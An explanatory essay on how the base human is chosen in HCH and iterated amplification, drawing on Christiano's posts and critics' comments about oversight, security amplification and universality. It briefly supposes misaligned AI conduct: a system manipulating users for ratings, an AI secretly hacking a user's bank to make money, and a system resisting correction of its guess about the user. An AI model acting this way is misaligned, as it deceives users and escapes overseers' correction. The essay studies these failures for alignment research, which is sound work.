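# Choosing the base human in HCH and iterated amplification

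## What are HCH and iterated amplification, and where does the human come in?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of building systems that do what people want), developed iterated amplification in the 2010s as a way of training AI systems. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the model in training, and the model then learns to give their joint answer quickly and by itself. The person uses copies of the improved model to answer a harder question, and the cycle repeats. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised version without machine learning, in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn.

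HCH and iterated amplification both begin with a particular human, the base human, usually written H. A team or a written procedure could fill the role, but people usually picture one careful individual. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes looks back on Christiano's programme and names two foundations for it. The first is the intuition that developers could build an AI that does only what its human supervisors would want, and the second is iterated amplification (often called IDA, for iterated distillation and amplification) as the way to build it. On that picture, the choice of supervisors matters a good deal.

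### Tasks too hard for a person to judge

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. For some tasks a program can compute the signal, as with the score in a game of Go. For others a person can supply it, by labelling an image or judging whether a car is driving well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that for some tasks neither works. No one person can design a city's transit system or a national economic policy, or take in enough of the evidence to judge reliably how good someone else's plan is. Waiting to see the results does eventually give an answer, but the paper puts the delay for transit systems at ten years.

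Developers tend instead to train on a stand-in that they can measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. The two are correlated well enough until a system optimises hard for satisfaction. It may then learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Ajeya Cotra's guest post summarising the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes a trade-off between two ways of training a system. If developers reward it for the eventual consequences of its actions, it can discover methods that no human knows, but it can also exploit any gap between the reward and what they wanted. If they train it to imitate an expert, that risk is much lower, though not zero, and its ability stops at about the expert's level. Christiano's idea was to start from imitation and still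 end up well above human ability.

### The training loop

Cotra's running example is a personal assistant. H trains a first model, A[0], to handle email, meetings and budgets the way H would. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it runs much faster, and H can run many copies of it. So H gives one copy the client's meeting schedule, another the lunch order, another the budget, and puts the results together. Cotra writes this larger system, H plus many copies of A[0] plus aids such as external memory, as Amplify(H, A[0]). It is slow and expensive and makes better decisions than H would alone. Building it is the amplification step. In the distillation step a new model, A[1], learns to reproduce quickly what Amplify(H, A[0]) does slowly. H then works with copies of A[1], A[2] learns from the result, and so on. Stuart Armstrong, in a critique of the scheme called *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*,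 puts the loop in one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H appears on the right-hand side of the formula for every n. This has confused readers of Cotra's post, because its text has the amplified system taking over H's role as overseer (the one who supplies the training data or judgments). One reader proposed rewriting the algorithm so that the amplified system replaces H altogether. Another objected that H is a human being and stays the same throughout. The objection fits the formula, and it matters for choosing the base human because that person's judgment enters at every round, not only at the start.

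Cotra assumes that A[0] can already imitate H at a nearly human level. Another reader called this misleading and pointed to a discussion in which Christiano had said he would probably correct it. The version that Christiano and colleagues describe doesn't need this assumption. Their model, X, begins by answering at random. H asks it for help, gets nonsense, and answers the easy questions unaided, so at this stage Amplify(H, X) amounts to H. X learns the easy answers. H can then give X simple pieces of slightly harder questions and does slightly better on them. X learns from this too, and can handle a wider range of questions. Even if ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one, X can still learn from the improvement.

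In their version, amplification means delegation. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁ that would help answer it, and X returns an answer A₁. This repeats a fixed number of times, k, and then H writes the final answer A using all of X's answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement of the same work, names two abilities that the person must have. The first is seeing what smaller parts make up a task. For example, "defend a collection of servers and routers" becomes separate questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is doing the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

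Cotra compares the loop with AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. There too, a slow procedure (a search through possible moves) improves on a fast model's choices, and the model then learns to make the better choices directly. But the rules of Go determine who has won. Christiano and colleagues stress that iterated amplification has no outside measure of a good answer. What counts as good is implicit in how the person divides questions and combines the replies, which usually takes value judgments as well as facts. They want X to learn the goal from H as it becomes competent. Because H's way of working is the standard, a poor choice of H can't show up as a low score.

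The safety argument resembles a proof by induction. It assumes that H is trustworthy. Each copy of A[0] acts as H would, so a system made of H and such copies should be trustworthy too. If distillation adds no new behaviour, A[1] is as trustworthy as the system it imitates, and the same reasoning applies to A[2]. Cotra uses the word "hope" at each of these steps and lists, among the conditions that seem necessary, that amplification and distillation each preserve alignment.

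Armstrong doubts that "preserve alignment" means anything definite. A spam filter is aligned so long as it can't influence who sends what, and people are not aligned even with their own interests in every circumstance. Armstrong thinks it would be manageable to show that A[n+1] is safe on A[n]'s tasks with A[n]'s powers, but the scheme needs A[n+1] to be safe on new tasks with new powers. The objection also applies to the start of the induction. H's good behavior in an office with ordinary helpers is evidence about ordinary tasks, but H will direct A[50] as well as A[0].

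### A model that stands in for the person

Asking a human to take part in every training example would cost far too much. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, the human predictor H′, to imitate what H does inside the loop. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some sampled questions with X's help, and the program records every subquestion and every final answer that H writes.
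2. H′ learns from these records to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and, again with X's help, answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X learns from the question-and-answer pairs that H′ produced.

H′ has to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning whole tasks. In toy experiments where a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H were enough, compared with tens of millions of examples for ordinary supervised learning. Training of H′ has to continue as X changes, because H's decisions depend on X's answers.

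So X learns almost entirely from a model of the person. Its training data includes any mistakes H′ makes in modeling H, as well as H's own mistakes about the world. Christiano and colleagues also say that X need not reason the way H does. Training uses H's way of splitting questions to generate answers, but X learns directly only from the answers and may reach them by a quite different route.

### Hugh and the machine

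HCH is the ideal behind iterated amplification. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which first appeared in January 2016, asks the reader to imagine a human called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The result is a tree of Hughs, in which each copy working on one question is a node. Christiano called HCH the best way he then knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

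Suppose distillation worked perfectly, A[0] were no help, and H always consulted two copies of the current model. A[1] would then match H alone. A[2] would match H with two assistants as good as H, a group of three people. A[3] would match H with two such groups, seven people in all. A reader of Cotra's post worked out that after n rounds the model is imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans. HCH is the limit of this procedure as the number of rounds goes to infinity. According to Hubinger (2020), *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reaching that limit would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

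HCH is also a fixed point of amplification, meaning that amplification leaves it unchanged. H with access to HCH is just HCH again, so Amplify(H, HCH) = HCH. Another round would not change a model that had reached this point. Christiano acknowledged in the comments that the equation may have more than one solution, some of them bad, when the copies' questions can form a loop.

Richard Kennaway, a commenter on Christiano's post, asked whether the tree ever stops, since a perfect copy of a Hugh who consults the machine will also consult the machine. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on what Hugh does. If he passes each question on unchanged, the tree goes on forever and nobody does any work. If he answers what he can and splits only what he can't, the questions get smaller at each level and the answers are passed back up. He could also send along a note of how far he and his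 copies have already divided the question, or report upwards that he got nowhere. So even the tree's basic good behaviour depends on Hugh having sensible habits.

Nobody can build an infinite tree of people, so Christiano defined versions that a developer could build. HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Max-HCHᴬ, for a reinforcement-learning algorithm A, is A's output when it maximises the evaluation given by a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. The human is therefore an example to imitate in HCHᴾ and a judge in max-HCHᴬ. For roughly this reason, one reader of Cotra's post thought imitation safe and the reward version unsafe.

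Rafael Harth, also commenting on Christiano's post, observed that HCH is a family of schemes with two settings, h for which human and t for how long each copy has to think. Time stops for each copy while it waits for answers from below. Another commenter asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten queries, which is about 1.1 billion person-days, or some three million years of work. Christiano's answer began "Depends on the human." He guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could pass each other references to stored work, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

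### One question, three levels

Christiano and colleagues sketch how a person might break up the question of which of two transit designs is better. Here is one branch of it as a tree of Hughs, cut to three levels:

- **Top:** Which design is better?
  - **Middle:** Which is more useful? Which costs less? What could go wrong with each?
    - **Bottom, under cost:** What will each cost to build? What will each cost to maintain? How much should a cost count if it falls decades from now?

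The top Hugh makes a judgment when he chooses those three middle questions, because how he splits the question determines what the tree will consider. In the paper's fuller version, a copy under "usefulness" asks which groups of users each design would serve badly. If Hugh isn't the sort of person to think of that question, no copy will work on it, and the final answer won't show that it was missed.

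The Hughs at the bottom answer their questions directly instead of splitting them. Two of the three cost questions are matters of fact, on which Hugh may be well or badly informed. The third is how patient to be, which he can't look up. Suppose the copies report that design A costs 900 million to build and 20 million a year to maintain, while design B costs 600 million and 40 million a year, and that both will run for thirty years. If the Hugh with the patience question discounts future costs at 2 per cent a year, A comes to about 1,350 million in total and B to about 1,500 million, so A is cheaper. At 7 per cent, A comes to about 1,150 million and B to about 1,100 million, so B is cheaper. Which design is cheaper therefore depends on how one person weighs future costs, a judgment made two levels below the original question.

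The answers then come back up the tree, and the Hughs who asked the subquestions combine them. The middle Hugh on cost does something close to arithmetic. The top Hugh has to weigh usefulness, cost and risk against one another, which takes value judgments about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. He uses his own values for this, although the person who asked about the transit system may be someone else.

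The human comes into the training loop at the same three points, except that H′ does most of the splitting and combining, and an earlier version of the model answers the bottom questions. When those answers rest on one of Hugh's judgments, the model is repeating what it learned in an earlier round.

### "Suitably prudent and wise"

Christiano's best case in 2016 was that the buildable versions of HCH would be as capable as the predictor or learner inside them and would stay true to the person's enlightened judgment. He added in brackets, "At least when the human is suitably prudent and wise," but did not define "prudent" or "wise."

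He was unsure how capable the system would be. The buildable versions clearly can't be more capable than the algorithm inside them. His intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its algorithm and that HCHᴾ probably couldn't. He was just as unsure whether the system would keep reflecting the person's judgment, and he saw a tradeoff between the two aims: "the more guarded the human, the less capable the system", but also the more likely it is to serve that human's interests.

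In the transit example, suppose a copy sends up an ingenious argument that both designs rest on a mistake and the city should build something else, and the top Hugh can't quite follow it. A guarded Hugh sets it aside. That protects the tree if the argument was confused or manipulative, but if it was sound, the tree loses the sort of insight that would have made it more useful than Hugh alone. A more adventurous Hugh would keep the insight if the argument was sound, but risks being misled if it wasn't. Since every node is Hugh, the same temperament operates throughout the tree, and caution that seems mild in one person may let very few new ideas reach the top from ten levels down.

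Christiano left open whether a prudent human can be both safe and capable. Four years later, Hubinger wrote that HCH's alignment and capability both depend on the humans in it. Its alignment is likely to depend heavily on the specific humans and the policy they follow. Whether it is capable enough depends on whether those humans can always break a task they can't do into easier ones. Hubinger adds that an arbitrary untrained person needn't be able to do this, only the sort of person whose answers the developers would actually collect.

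## Is the base human one person, a team or a process?

In the thought experiment, Hugh works alone. He has a question, a machine and his own judgment, and nobody checks what he writes. In one philosophy student's paper on HCH, he works in a sealed research wing with a library and a computer, and sends questions to his copies by pneumatic tube. An outside organisation chose him carefully and depends entirely on him from then on.

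A commenter on the paper replied that nobody would build it like this. In a working version of iterated amplification, H would almost certainly be a group of researchers who use software and consult outsiders, or more generally whatever process generates the answers in the training data. The commenter suggested reading H as "human process". The student thought a research group with bylaws and tools might be harder to lead astray than one person. The commenter still saw some use in beginning with one person, because anyone who pictures a team from the start may dismiss problems too quickly.

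### Contractors, coaching and disagreements

Christiano described H in much the same way in *AMA*, an online question session he held in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. When a questioner worried that H might come to have reasons for not answering straightforwardly, Christiano replied in part that H "isn't some human isolated from the world". He compared H to the way developers already collected training data from outside contractors. The contractors and the people designing the model discuss the labelling, the values it might reflect, and cases where two people disagree. The developers coach the contractors, go over tricky examples with them, and watch for systematic gaps between what the contractors do and what the developers want.

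In the transit example, a single Hugh who discounts future costs at 7 per cent will do so every time, and nobody will notice that he has made a choice. But if two contractors answer the same question, one using 2 per cent and the other 7, they will recommend different designs. Whoever runs the process can then write a rule or ask the city. So choosing the base human also means choosing the people who write the guidelines and settle disputes, and they may affect the model more than any single contractor does.

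The reply also bears on the earlier worry that H will have to direct helpers far more powerful than any H has worked with. Christiano proposes that the developers collect H's answers to the kinds of questions that matter, from people they are actually working with, rather than extrapolate from H's conduct on easy questions. The questioner doubted that this could cover everything. After release, for example, a question might reveal the asker's resources or motives, and the training questions may have contained no such hints.

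Christiano also said that H makes few value judgments and needn't be especially creative or wise, because H's job is to help build a procedure that responds properly to evidence. That is much less than was expected of the "prudent and wise" human of 2016. The questioner answered that people who can reply in free text make an implicit value judgment every time they reply. The transit tree supports the questioner, since Hugh was already making a judgment when he chose his three middle questions. A colleague reading his list could notice what he had left out, but developers get that benefit only if they pay for a second reader who isn't inclined to forget the same thing.

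It is also less clear what a "copy" of a process would be. Taken literally, each node in HCH would contain the whole arrangement, with its contractors, meetings and guidelines, working on one subquestion. In the training loop, H′ (the model that stands in for the human) learns only from the subquestions and answers that H writes down. If the contractors argue for an hour and then write one line, the hour of argument is not in its training data. If they never settle on a shared way of working, H′ learns to predict a mixture of several people, and may combine one person's way of splitting a question with another's way of weighing the replies.

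### The overseer and the user

Whoever makes up H, the person who uses the finished system is usually someone else. Christiano drew this distinction in a discussion where another participant hoped to deal with human weaknesses by training the people who supervise the AI. These overseers supply examples of helpful and correctable reasoning, because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to program it. The finished AI is then meant to help users get what they really want. Christiano agreed that training can improve overseers, but he didn't think it made sense to talk of replacing users with highly trained supervisors, since users are the people the AI is supposed to help.

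Christiano usually imagines the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as something like a visitor to Google's site. The engineer trains a general question-answering system, and software turns it into an assistant by asking it questions of the form "What should the agent do next?" When a customer called Alice types a request, the system answers the engineer's question rather than answering Alice directly. That question is roughly what the agent should do, given Alice's request, in order to be corrigible to her. "Corrigible" is Christiano's word for an AI that helps people stay informed, correct its mistakes and keep control of it. The system gets the same kind of question during training, so Alice doesn't replace the engineer as overseer when the system is deployed.

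So Alice gets help because the engineer set up the question that way. Christiano conceded that corrigibility to the overseer leads to corrigibility to the user only if "the overseer is appropriately motivated". He expected the resulting agent to be imperfectly corrigible because Google engineers have imperfect motives, and he thought this was similar to people's relationships around other technologies.

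The other participant in this exchange asked him how much of the original meaning of "corrigible" remained. The system will presumably refuse if Alice asks for its source code or how to hack into a bank. Google also won't let her modify it or shut it down, although "corrigible" originally described an AI that didn't resist when its operators did those things. The participant suggested saying that the system is helpful as far as Google's policies allow. That seems a fairer description of what Alice gets, and it makes the company's policies part of H, along with the contractors and their guidelines.

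The choice of H determines who does the overseer's job. It affects how the AI interprets "help Alice", how hard it tries to find out what she wants, and where it refuses, but it doesn't determine what she wants. The top Hugh in the transit tree confused the overseer's role with the residents' when he weighed usefulness against cost by his own values. If he had kept the roles separate, he would have asked a copy to find out how the city's residents weigh usefulness against cost.

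Alice may have weaknesses of her own, and a better H is not the main remedy for them. Christiano suggested learning more about what corrupts people's values, building AI systems that are good at helping people clarify what they want, and getting the designers of potentially manipulative technology to set better defaults.

### Whole tasks or fragments

Even if developers choose their overseers well, how much the finished system reflects those people depends partly on how much of each task they see. One researcher's summary distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer receives a request in ordinary language and has between fifteen minutes and a day to handle it. The overseer reads as much of the material as time allows, delegates parts of the task, and reads the results. The main requirement is that the overseer is trying to help. Hugh and contractors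 both work this way. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a limited, fixed set and passes everything else to other copies without reading it.

The restriction is for security. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group's work. If ten copies of one person read the same argument, all ten will act on it, so adding copies doesn't protect the group. Christiano's plan is to cut each question into pieces until no node reads anything complicated enough to contain an attack.

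To say what "complicated" means, he imagines picking questions at random by any of a great variety of methods that aren't actively malicious. Write µ(Q) for the probability that this produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

The method treats common questions as simple and peculiar ones as complex. Half the time, it takes a random question and picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it, so a subquestion that could have come from many different questions counts as simple. For example, "When did this happen?" might come up in answering a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu.

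Suppose each question has N subquestions. The probability of a given subquestion is then more than the combined probability of all its possible parent questions, divided by 2N. The subquestion is therefore simpler than its parent if no one parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of that combined probability. With N at 16, the limit is one part in 32, so each cut has to discard about five bits of information about the original question. Christiano was certain that this wasn't the right definition and expected somebody to find a better one. The argument does show that the protection comes from losing context, so a cut achieves little if a node can guess the whole question from its fragment.

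Decomposition stops at questions too simple to divide, and H has to be safe on all of those, so it still matters who H is. For his estimates, Christiano assumes a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom the developers have briefed on every danger they can think of. Ten testers who each write a question every thirty seconds would produce about two million in a working year. He guesses that people trying to find attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so ten testers could cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions in about a year. He would be surprised if they found an attack that worked on a careful overseer, and if they did, he thinks the developers could probably strengthen the overseer against it.

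He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions, fairly unsafe at 10³⁰, and unsure in between. The summary that introduced the two kinds of oversight converts these numbers into amounts of text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ possibilities let the overseer see any phrase of two words, and 10³⁰ allow about seven. A person picked for good judgment would therefore apply it to a few words at a time.

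### The impoverished overseer

Some abilities are lost when work is divided this way. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who discussed the scheme with Christiano at length, gave the example of translation. A person who has seen a great many English phrases next to their French versions can translate a new sentence, but may have no access to that knowledge except by translating, and so be unable to break the job into steps for someone else. Christiano accepted the loss. Under his proposal no translator would see an entire sentence, so the translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might retain no French and have only general advice, such as consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", a version of the human who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

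Christiano hopes that the impoverished overseer remains universal, meaning that enough copies working together could still become arbitrarily capable. The copies would not have the translator's skill, but they could learn French from outside sources, including human translators, and store what they learned. Using outside sources has its own risks, though Christiano thought this approach might at least separate those risks from the training of the agent.

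Wei Dai doubted that this would be enough, because he suspected that helping someone is a skill like translating. To help a person, H builds a picture of them from everything available, including a general sense of what people are like. H uses that picture to work out what the request means, and balances the request against the person's values and the need to keep them in control. H couldn't write out most of this as instructions. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally without noticing, because even seeing that a sentence is ambiguous takes a good grasp of language. In one of Wei Dai's examples, a user asks an AI to make some money and the AI hacks into the user's bank undetected, not knowing that the user would think this wrong.

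He didn't think learning from outsiders solved the problem either. If the system learns from them in large chunks, it may corrupt them and then learn corrupted lessons. If it learns in small chunks, it will miss the same knowledge as before. And if the lowest nodes only carry out literal instructions, he couldn't see what they added to ordinary machine learning on the same sources.

This objection matters for the choice of person because developers would presumably pick somebody for how they handle whole situations. Tact, common sense and a feeling for what someone really meant don't show up much in answers to two-word questions.

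Christiano responded by asking less of the overseer. He classed the bank hack as a mistake, to be fixed by making the system more competent. He would have called it a failure of corrigibility if the AI had hidden the hack because it knew the user would correct it. He agreed that a small "core" of reasoning, his term for the basic responses from which the tree builds everything else, could not reliably spot ambiguities and errors. He wanted a core that doesn't start to work against the user's control as it grows, and that gets better at modelling users and noticing ambiguity when more copies work together. Wei Dai later added a note to his objection saying he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano, and Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive. They still disagreed about whether such a core could safely learn enough about helping people.

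Christiano had a little evidence that small pieces of reasoning can add up to a skill that nobody can explain. He played three rounds of a game, inspired by the work of the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters argue about what an image contains and a judge may look at only one pixel. One debater says the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If challenged on the ears, the debater says that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and the argument narrows in this way to a single pixel. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could classify the image by following the same chain of claims in reverse. But the debaters in his game had seen the picture and knew which claims to make. A tree of nodes that each see a fragment has to find those claims, which looks like the harder part.

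The summary's author became more nervous about the scheme. With high-bandwidth oversight, an AI learns to reason from people and picks up some of their common sense about human motives. With low-bandwidth oversight, people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns that explicit reasoning. The author warned against counting the advantages of high-bandwidth oversight in favour of the low-bandwidth version, because Christiano was mostly confident in the low-bandwidth version. High-bandwidth oversight might still serve as a stopgap, for limited tasks and a limited time, or other measures might make it safe. Without such measures, it remains vulnerable to an attack on one copy that spreads to the rest.

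### An algorithm in place of H

If the overseer answers only a fixed set of questions, the developers could ask H each question once and reuse the recorded answers. Christiano points out that if the impoverished overseer is universal, consulting such a lookup table enough times can produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. At the testers' rate of 200,000 questions a year, one person would need 5,000 years to answer a billion questions, so a team, or a model trained to imitate the person, would have to fill in most of the table.

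A table of this kind still depends on the choice of H, because someone else's answers would make a different table. An algorithm worked out from theory wouldn't depend on whose answers were used. Wei Dai concluded that with such an algorithm, the scheme needs no human overseer, only the algorithm as the initial H. He asked why anyone should use iterated amplification to approximate the algorithm when a more specialised method might do. Christiano replied that the algorithm might be exponentially slow, and that amplification could turn it into something competitive with mainstream machine learning. He would happily use another method that could do the same, but he didn't know of one.

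Wei Dai also suspected that low-bandwidth oversight was already close to this point. The overseer sees only small inputs, and Dai found it hard to think of any training that would let them model users reliably, unless it amounted to telling them to execute a hand-written algorithm. Christiano disagreed, saying that people restricted to small inputs still have far more expressive power than anything hand-coded.

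One of Christiano's own examples gives some support to Wei Dai's suspicion. Suppose a node asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best by those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues a guess about the user and has no reason to let the user correct it. Christiano suggested asking instead what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check the guess. He says that avoiding such traps takes more than "being sensible", and that he expects it to go well only because he expects progress in the theory. An overseer who avoids them by following the theory is already partly following a procedure.

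The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for seeking a mathematical theory of ideal reasoning, was an obvious candidate to supply an explicit algorithm. Christiano thought that if such work proved valuable, it would most likely be by finding a core for amplification to build on. He expected the core to automate the way people go about answering questions, such as what the right theory of decision-making is, rather than to contain the answers.

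When Christiano separated the overseer from the user, he said that success in this sort of research could remove the overseer's role. The user's role would remain, since the AI would still be helping someone. He estimated that, if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it uses an explicit core that people understand, and about a 50 per cent chance that it uses "a messy core learned from humans". With a messy core, the developers still have to decide which humans it learns from.

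## How able does the base human have to be?

Christiano said that the power of a ten-level tree depends on the human, but he didn't say how much. The hope behind HCH is that, above a certain level of human ability, the tree's power depends very little on the human. Developers could then choose a base human for care and good character without also needing a genius.

### The idea of a threshold

Computing machines offer a model for this hope. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine could calculate only certain kinds of tables. His later Analytical Engine was designed to read instructions from punched cards and select the next card based on its results so far. This made the design universal, meaning that with enough time and storage it could have done any calculation a modern computer can. A better machine would have been faster but couldn't have done any calculations beyond these.

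The universality threshold is a supposed minimum level of ability for the base human. Suppose that human, Hugh, can follow written instructions, break a question into smaller ones, check a step in an argument and keep orderly notes. A large enough tree of Hughs might then reach any conclusion that a simpler reasoning process could reach, if necessary by working through that process by hand. A cleverer Hugh would need a smaller tree. Below the threshold, adding more Hughs doesn't help, because if Hugh can't tell a valid step from an invalid one, neither can the copies he asks to check it.

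If the idea is right, it takes little extra training to make up for differences in talent above the threshold. In the idealised training loop, each round adds a level to the tree, so if every Hugh consults ten copies, each round makes the tree about ten times larger. A less able Hugh who needs a hundred times as much labour as a more able one therefore needs two extra rounds of training. This assumes that distillation loses nothing and that extra labour can substitute for talent. Most of the dispute is about the second assumption.

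### Ascription universality

Christiano tried to make the idea precise with a property he calls ascription universality. A question-answering system A, such as HCH, is universal if it is better informed than any other computation C, provided that A gets slightly more computing power than C. Without that extra computing power, no system could qualify, because there is always a larger program that contains more information.

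To find out what A believes, one asks it. C may not answer questions, so an observer looks at how C works and ascribes beliefs to it in any reasonable way. The same observer also decides which of the two is better informed. Write 𝔼 for the observer's own expectations, and 𝔼ᴬ and 𝔼ᶜ for those of A and C. A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

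𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)]

Whatever the observer learns about what A and C believe, their best guess about X equals their best guess of A's opinion of X. So if the observer knows A's opinion, hearing C's gives them no reason to depart from it.

For example, C might try a vast number of programs on labelled photographs, keep the one that labels them best, and run it on a new photograph. The winning program might work by detecting a curve that is common in photographs of dogs. Nobody designed it to do that, but it has a good record, so an observer should take its verdict seriously. For HCH to be universal, the Hughs have to find out that the program is detecting the curve and what the curve implies about the new photograph. In Christiano's sketch, they would notice the program's good record, search for hypotheses linking its internal numbers to things in the photograph, and keep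 the one that explained the most.

He didn't prove that a tree of any particular human has this property. He calls the definition preliminary and his argument for the hardest cases speculative, and the word "reasonable" in the definition has no exact meaning. He doesn't expect universality if people in the tree can receive unrestricted input, so he has in mind the restricted overseer who sees only small tasks. The definition also doesn't specify which people are above the threshold.

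Christiano's definition of universality makes the base human's knowledge matter. The observer has to trust a universal system on everything, so the system must know whatever the observer knows. Christiano's example is that a debate he judges might be universal from his point of view, but a debate judged by Alice could not be unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew. He considers this a defect in the definition and hopes somebody will fix it.

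A commenter asked why a guarantee that holds only from a restricted point of view should reassure anyone. Christiano replied that if he convinced you that someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to turn out well, you should be pretty happy with that, even though the AI might cause a chemical disaster that any chemist would have foreseen. Someone choosing a base human might instead conclude from this example that the team should include a chemist.

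### A billion people for one day

Counting the person at the top as the first level, the labour in Christiano's ten-level tree, with ten queries and one day for each person, comes to

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days

If each person thinks for one day and everyone above the bottom level can ask ten others, a tree with nine levels below the top person contains about 1.11 billion people, for a total of 1.11 billion days of thought. One billion of these people are at the bottom and have nobody to ask, while the other 111 million divide questions and combine answers. Any single line from top to bottom contains only ten people, and so ten days of thought. Adding a tenth level below the top person would make the total about ten times as large.

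Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, which took mathematicians and physicists about 240 years. But the tree's three million years contain a lot of repetition, because each person communicates only with whoever asked them a question and whoever they ask in turn. In the comments under *Humans Consulting HCH*, Vaniver pointed out that separate branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. This is probably why Christiano made his guess depend on letting the copies pass each other references to stored work.

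The commenter who doubted that anyone could become fluent in calculus in a day also asked him to describe a typical day at each level of the tree. The question got no reply, and the guess is hard to assess without such a description. Richard Kennaway raised a more basic doubt, writing that even if the tree works, it only produces the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster.

Hugh alone might get a long way in three million years, so the tree would be impressive enough if Kennaway were right. But Hugh alone would remember what he learned. On day 400 he could use the calculus he had learned on days 1 to 399, whereas each copy in the tree starts its single day with only what Hugh knew at the outset. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew a similar distinction. He was fairly optimistic that a human thinking for a very long time could reach what people now regard as superhuman performance,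 but he thought amplification faced a stronger requirement because it has to do this in one particular structured way.

### A textbook nobody understands

Shah was commenting on *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), an essay Christiano first posted in 2016. The essay begins with an easy case, in which an assistant can't say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water but can say how much of each will dissolve in a litre. A person who knows only enough chemistry to ask for those two amounts gets the answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms, and can report that sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

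The hard case is writing a very good textbook on general relativity when H works for one day and has never encountered calculus. The natural approaches require at least one copy of H to understand the theory, and a day may be too short for that, whatever the copy reads. If so, the understanding would have to be spread across a great many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano says only that this sounds hard. He thinks the most interesting obstacle to study is a concept slightly too complicated for any one copy to grasp.

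He also gives a toy case in which copying provably fails. Suppose someone's brain stores a random function. You read the person a string of ones and zeros at one digit a second, the person replies 0 or 1, and there is no other way to learn the reply. If each copy works for N seconds, nobody in the tree can learn the reply to a string of N + 1 digits, however many copies there are, because no copy lasts long enough to hear the whole string. The loss doesn't matter if the replies are just random bits, but if they contain information about how to make accurate predictions, Christiano says "we may actually be in trouble", since a rival system that has the information could win.

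The time allowed to each copy can therefore matter as much as talent. Rafael Harth, another commenter on HCH, thought it unclear whether there is any human whose one-hour copies would form a superintelligent tree. He said this depends on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small tasks that make sense on their own.

In another comment on *Capability amplification*, Chris Leong noted that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one. Applied to people, this means that the person who does best alone may not be the best base human. For example, a mathematician who sees answers at once but can't explain how might be a worse choice than a slower colleague who always knows what to ask next.

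### Insight that comes in one piece

Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician, was about as far as anyone has been from that slower colleague. He compiled nearly 3,900 results in his short life, and other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. He credited the results to his family goddess and said he saw scrolls of mathematics in visions.

In one story, someone read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, an endless nested fraction, that solved every puzzle of this type. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

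A tree of Hughs could solve the puzzle too. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so the top Hugh asks 451 copies to test one street length each. One of them finds that 288 × 289 / 2 = 41,616, which is 204 squared. The answer is therefore house 204 on a street of 288, but the 451 answers contain no hint of the continued fraction.

Alex Zhu raised a difficulty for universality in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* If HCH is ascription universal, it should be at least as well informed as an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepted that reasoning in explicit verbal steps is good enough to check Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have checked them. But Zhu saw no reason to think such reasoning could come up with them, and knew of nobody since who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

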